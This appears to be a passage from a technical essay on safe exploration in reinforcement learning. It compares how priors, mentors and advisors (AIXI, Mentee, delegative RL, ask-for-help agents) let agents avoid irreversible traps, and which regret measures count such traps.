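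Weighting environments by program length doesn't remove the disagreement, because the weights depend on the programming language. Suppose we scale the rewards in L and R so that their totals are finite, and the shortest program for R is one bit longer than the one for L. L then has twice the weight of R, and going left scores twice as much on this pair as going right. In another language, the program for L might be longer. The "dogmatic prior" that makes AIXI expect low reward if it leaves a chosen policy is a more extreme case of the same dependence.

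Average reward can also use a prior. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes maximising expected average reward with limited computing power. Its probabilities express the designer's beliefs about the environment. It uses the lower limit of the average, which exists whenever rewards are bounded. For the sequence with runs of doubling length, for example, this limit is 1/3. By this measure, the direct route scores 9u and the safe route scores 4, so the direct route scores higher if u is above 4/9.

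This version counts the lasting effect of a trap, but as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, an agent could still waste its first 10,000 steps without lowering its score. They expect this to matter little in continual learning. Their example is an agent that repeatedly chooses between two coins of unknown bias. If someone keeps replacing the coins, a slow learner loses reward after every replacement, which lowers its average. This argument applies only when losses recur, so it doesn't cover the robot, which can enter the wreck only once.

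### Mentee and its mentor

A prior stands in for knowledge that the agent can't safely gather by itself. A mentor who already knows something about the environment can also supply it. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee as an alternative to the asymptotically optimal agents that, by their theorem, end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee keeps probabilities for all computable environments and for a list of policies that its mentor might be following. It normally takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward, but with probability β it lets the mentor choose:

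β = Σ min(1, (η/m) I_(m,k)) / (m²(m + 1)), where m runs over the positive integers and k from 0 to m − 1.

I_(m,k) is the information that Mentee expected, k steps ago, to gain from letting the mentor act for m steps, and η is a constant. For each m there are m terms, which add up to at most 1/(m(m + 1)), so β can't exceed 1. The terms with k > 0 keep β from dropping partway through an informative stretch of mentoring.

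Mentee begins with a finite amount of uncertainty, so the information it can still gain runs out. Cohen and colleagues prove that β tends to 0 with probability 1 and that, for any positive margin, Mentee's value eventually stays no more than that margin below the mentor's. By then Mentee can accurately predict what following the mentor would earn, so it would detect if it were doing worse. The proof assumes a bounded effective horizon, as does the proof for Inq.

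The theorem requires only that the mentor's policy is on Mentee's list and that the true environment is computable, so the mentor need not be nearly optimal. For Mentee to be safe, the mentor must also not do the things we want Mentee to avoid. Cohen and colleagues prefer this arrangement to a mentor who vetoes dangerous actions. In a complex environment, a person may never take some dangerous series of actions simply because it is unfamiliar, but may not recognise the danger if an agent starts on it.

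An experiment tested an approximation of Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Reward dispensers stood at least five moves from the start and gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that gave a reward of −30 on every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee received more reward than the mentor, and more than Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling, all of which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee let the mentor act on about 6.7% of steps.

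The prior probably helped too. Mentee initially considered a cell equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, so it had good reason to avoid unknown cells even when choosing for itself. Mentee would not infer that a cell is dangerous just because the mentor avoids it, since it treats the environment and the mentor's policy as independent.

Mentee's formal guarantee fails the test with L and R. The theorem compares Mentee's value with what the mentor would earn if it took over from Mentee's current history. If Mentee acts for itself on the first step and goes right in L, the mentor couldn't earn anything from there either, so the guarantee still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that Mentee may still destroy itself through poor generalisation while it pursues reward.

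### Delegating the dangerous steps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a stricter standard, in which regret is the best possible discounted value from the first step minus the agent's own. An agent that goes right in L therefore has the maximum regret of 1. On each step, the agent can act for itself or delegate to an advisor, whose action has the same effect on the environment as if the agent had taken it.

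The advisor must be "ε-sane", meaning that it never takes an action that lowers the best value still available in the limit as γ approaches 1, and that in every state it takes a Blackwell-optimal action with probability above ε. It can otherwise perform poorly. In a bandit problem, where no action does lasting harm, an advisor that picks at random is ε-sane if ε is small enough. An agent that always delegated to it would never improve, so the agent must surpass its advisor to achieve low regret.

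The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the advisor's policy. It chooses among them by a form of Thompson sampling, keeping each draw for a fixed number of steps. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers possible. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never takes an unsafe one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor.

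With L and R on the list, neither action passes this check on the first step, so the agent delegates, and the advisor goes to the side with the reward. Unlike Mentee, this agent learns about the environment from the advisor's choices.

Kosoy proves that for γ close enough to 1, the regret is at most a constant times (1 − γ)^(1/4). The number of delegations is typically on the order of (1 − γ)^(−1/4). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999999 makes the horizon 10,000 times longer, reduces the regret bound to a tenth and increases the number of delegations about tenfold. The constant grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so the bound is useful only for short lists of hypotheses or extremely long horizons. The agent's settings also depend on γ, so each horizon has its own policy, as each lifetime m did in Hutter's theorem.

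The definition of safety causes a familiar problem when every route carries some risk. In the original example, a sane advisor never sends the delivery robot through the crowd. But if the safe route carries even a tiny risk, the best achievable long-run average is 0 after any action. Every action then counts as safe, so a sane advisor may sometimes choose the crowd.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

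The agents in the two papers by Plaut and co-authors also rely on a mentor, but they need no prior over environments. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* measures survival by the product of the agent's payoffs, where the payoff on each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step. An agent that survives each step with probability 0.9999 has a nearly perfect average payoff, but its probability of surviving 10,000 steps is only 0.37. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, and the goal is for total regret, not just average regret per step, to tend to 0 as the planned lifetime T grows.

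The agent judges what is familiar by distance. Under an assumption called local generalisation, following the mentor's advice for one state in another lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant times the distance between the two. For instance, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same action. The agent proposes an action and checks whether the mentor has taken it in a similar enough state. If not, the agent asks the mentor what to do.

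Under this assumption, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often can still do arbitrarily badly, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe. The mentor's policy must also come from a class that is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is that the class has a finite Littlestone dimension d, which means that a learner who sees the right answer after every prediction makes at most d mistakes.

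Plaut and colleagues extend the result from survival to reward in MDPs that may contain traps. They define regret as the mentor's expected total reward minus the agent's if each ran separately for T steps from the same start. If the mentor reaches Heaven and the agent Hell, the regret is T − 1, so the loss counts in full.

This regret is the reward lost by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the same states, plus the reward lost by reaching worse states. A mistake can reduce the reward by at most one unit on each remaining step. The total regret is therefore at most T + 1 times the bound for avoiding catastrophe, in the version that adds payoffs instead of multiplying them. Since that bound tends to 0, the average regret per step does too. The rate at which the agent asks for help also tends to 0.

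If n numbers describe a state, the average regret after T steps shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+2)), which can be extremely slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it reaches 0.01 after 10^8 steps for n = 1, but only after 10^44 steps for n = 10. The agent must also observe the full state and measure distances between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has yet built.

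The guarantee holds even if the mentor is bad, because it only compares the agent with the mentor. If the mentor always sends the delivery robot through the crowd, the robot can do the same and have no regret. Kosoy's agent avoids this problem because it is compared with the best possible policy, but this requires an advisor who is never wrong about permanent harm.

Subtracting the mentor's total doesn't change which of two agents scores higher in a given environment, so this regret ranks agents the same way as expected total reward over T steps. The mentor only provides a standard that an agent can reach without already knowing where the traps are.

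### What a single run can't show

| Measure | Needs a reset | Needs a prior | Needs a mentor | Orders agents | Counts traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation regret (Bowling and Elelimy) | No | No | No | No | Only until the agent is trapped |
| Value from the first step, averaged over environments | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, according to the prior |
| Matching the mentor from the agent's own history (Cohen and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes, with a policy on the agent's list | No | No |
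| Regret against the best policy (Kosoy) | No | Yes, over a finite list | Yes, one that never does permanent harm | Yes | Yes |
| Regret against the mentor from the same start (Plaut and colleagues) | Only to measure it directly | No | Yes, with a learnable policy | Yes | Yes, if the mentor avoids them |

The two learning agents with regret guarantees need the prior and the mentor to keep their regret low, but someone who knew the environment could calculate Kosoy's regret without either.

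Every measure in the table that counts traps needs a prior or a mentor. L shows why it is hard to do without both. Suppose an agent goes right on its first step and then receives 0 forever. It may be in L, where going left would have earned 1 on every step, or in a third environment where both directions earn 0. The agent's history is the same in both cases, so any score we calculate from that history alone, including the growth rate along a single run, must also be the same. To give the agent a lower score in L, we need information about the path it didn't take.
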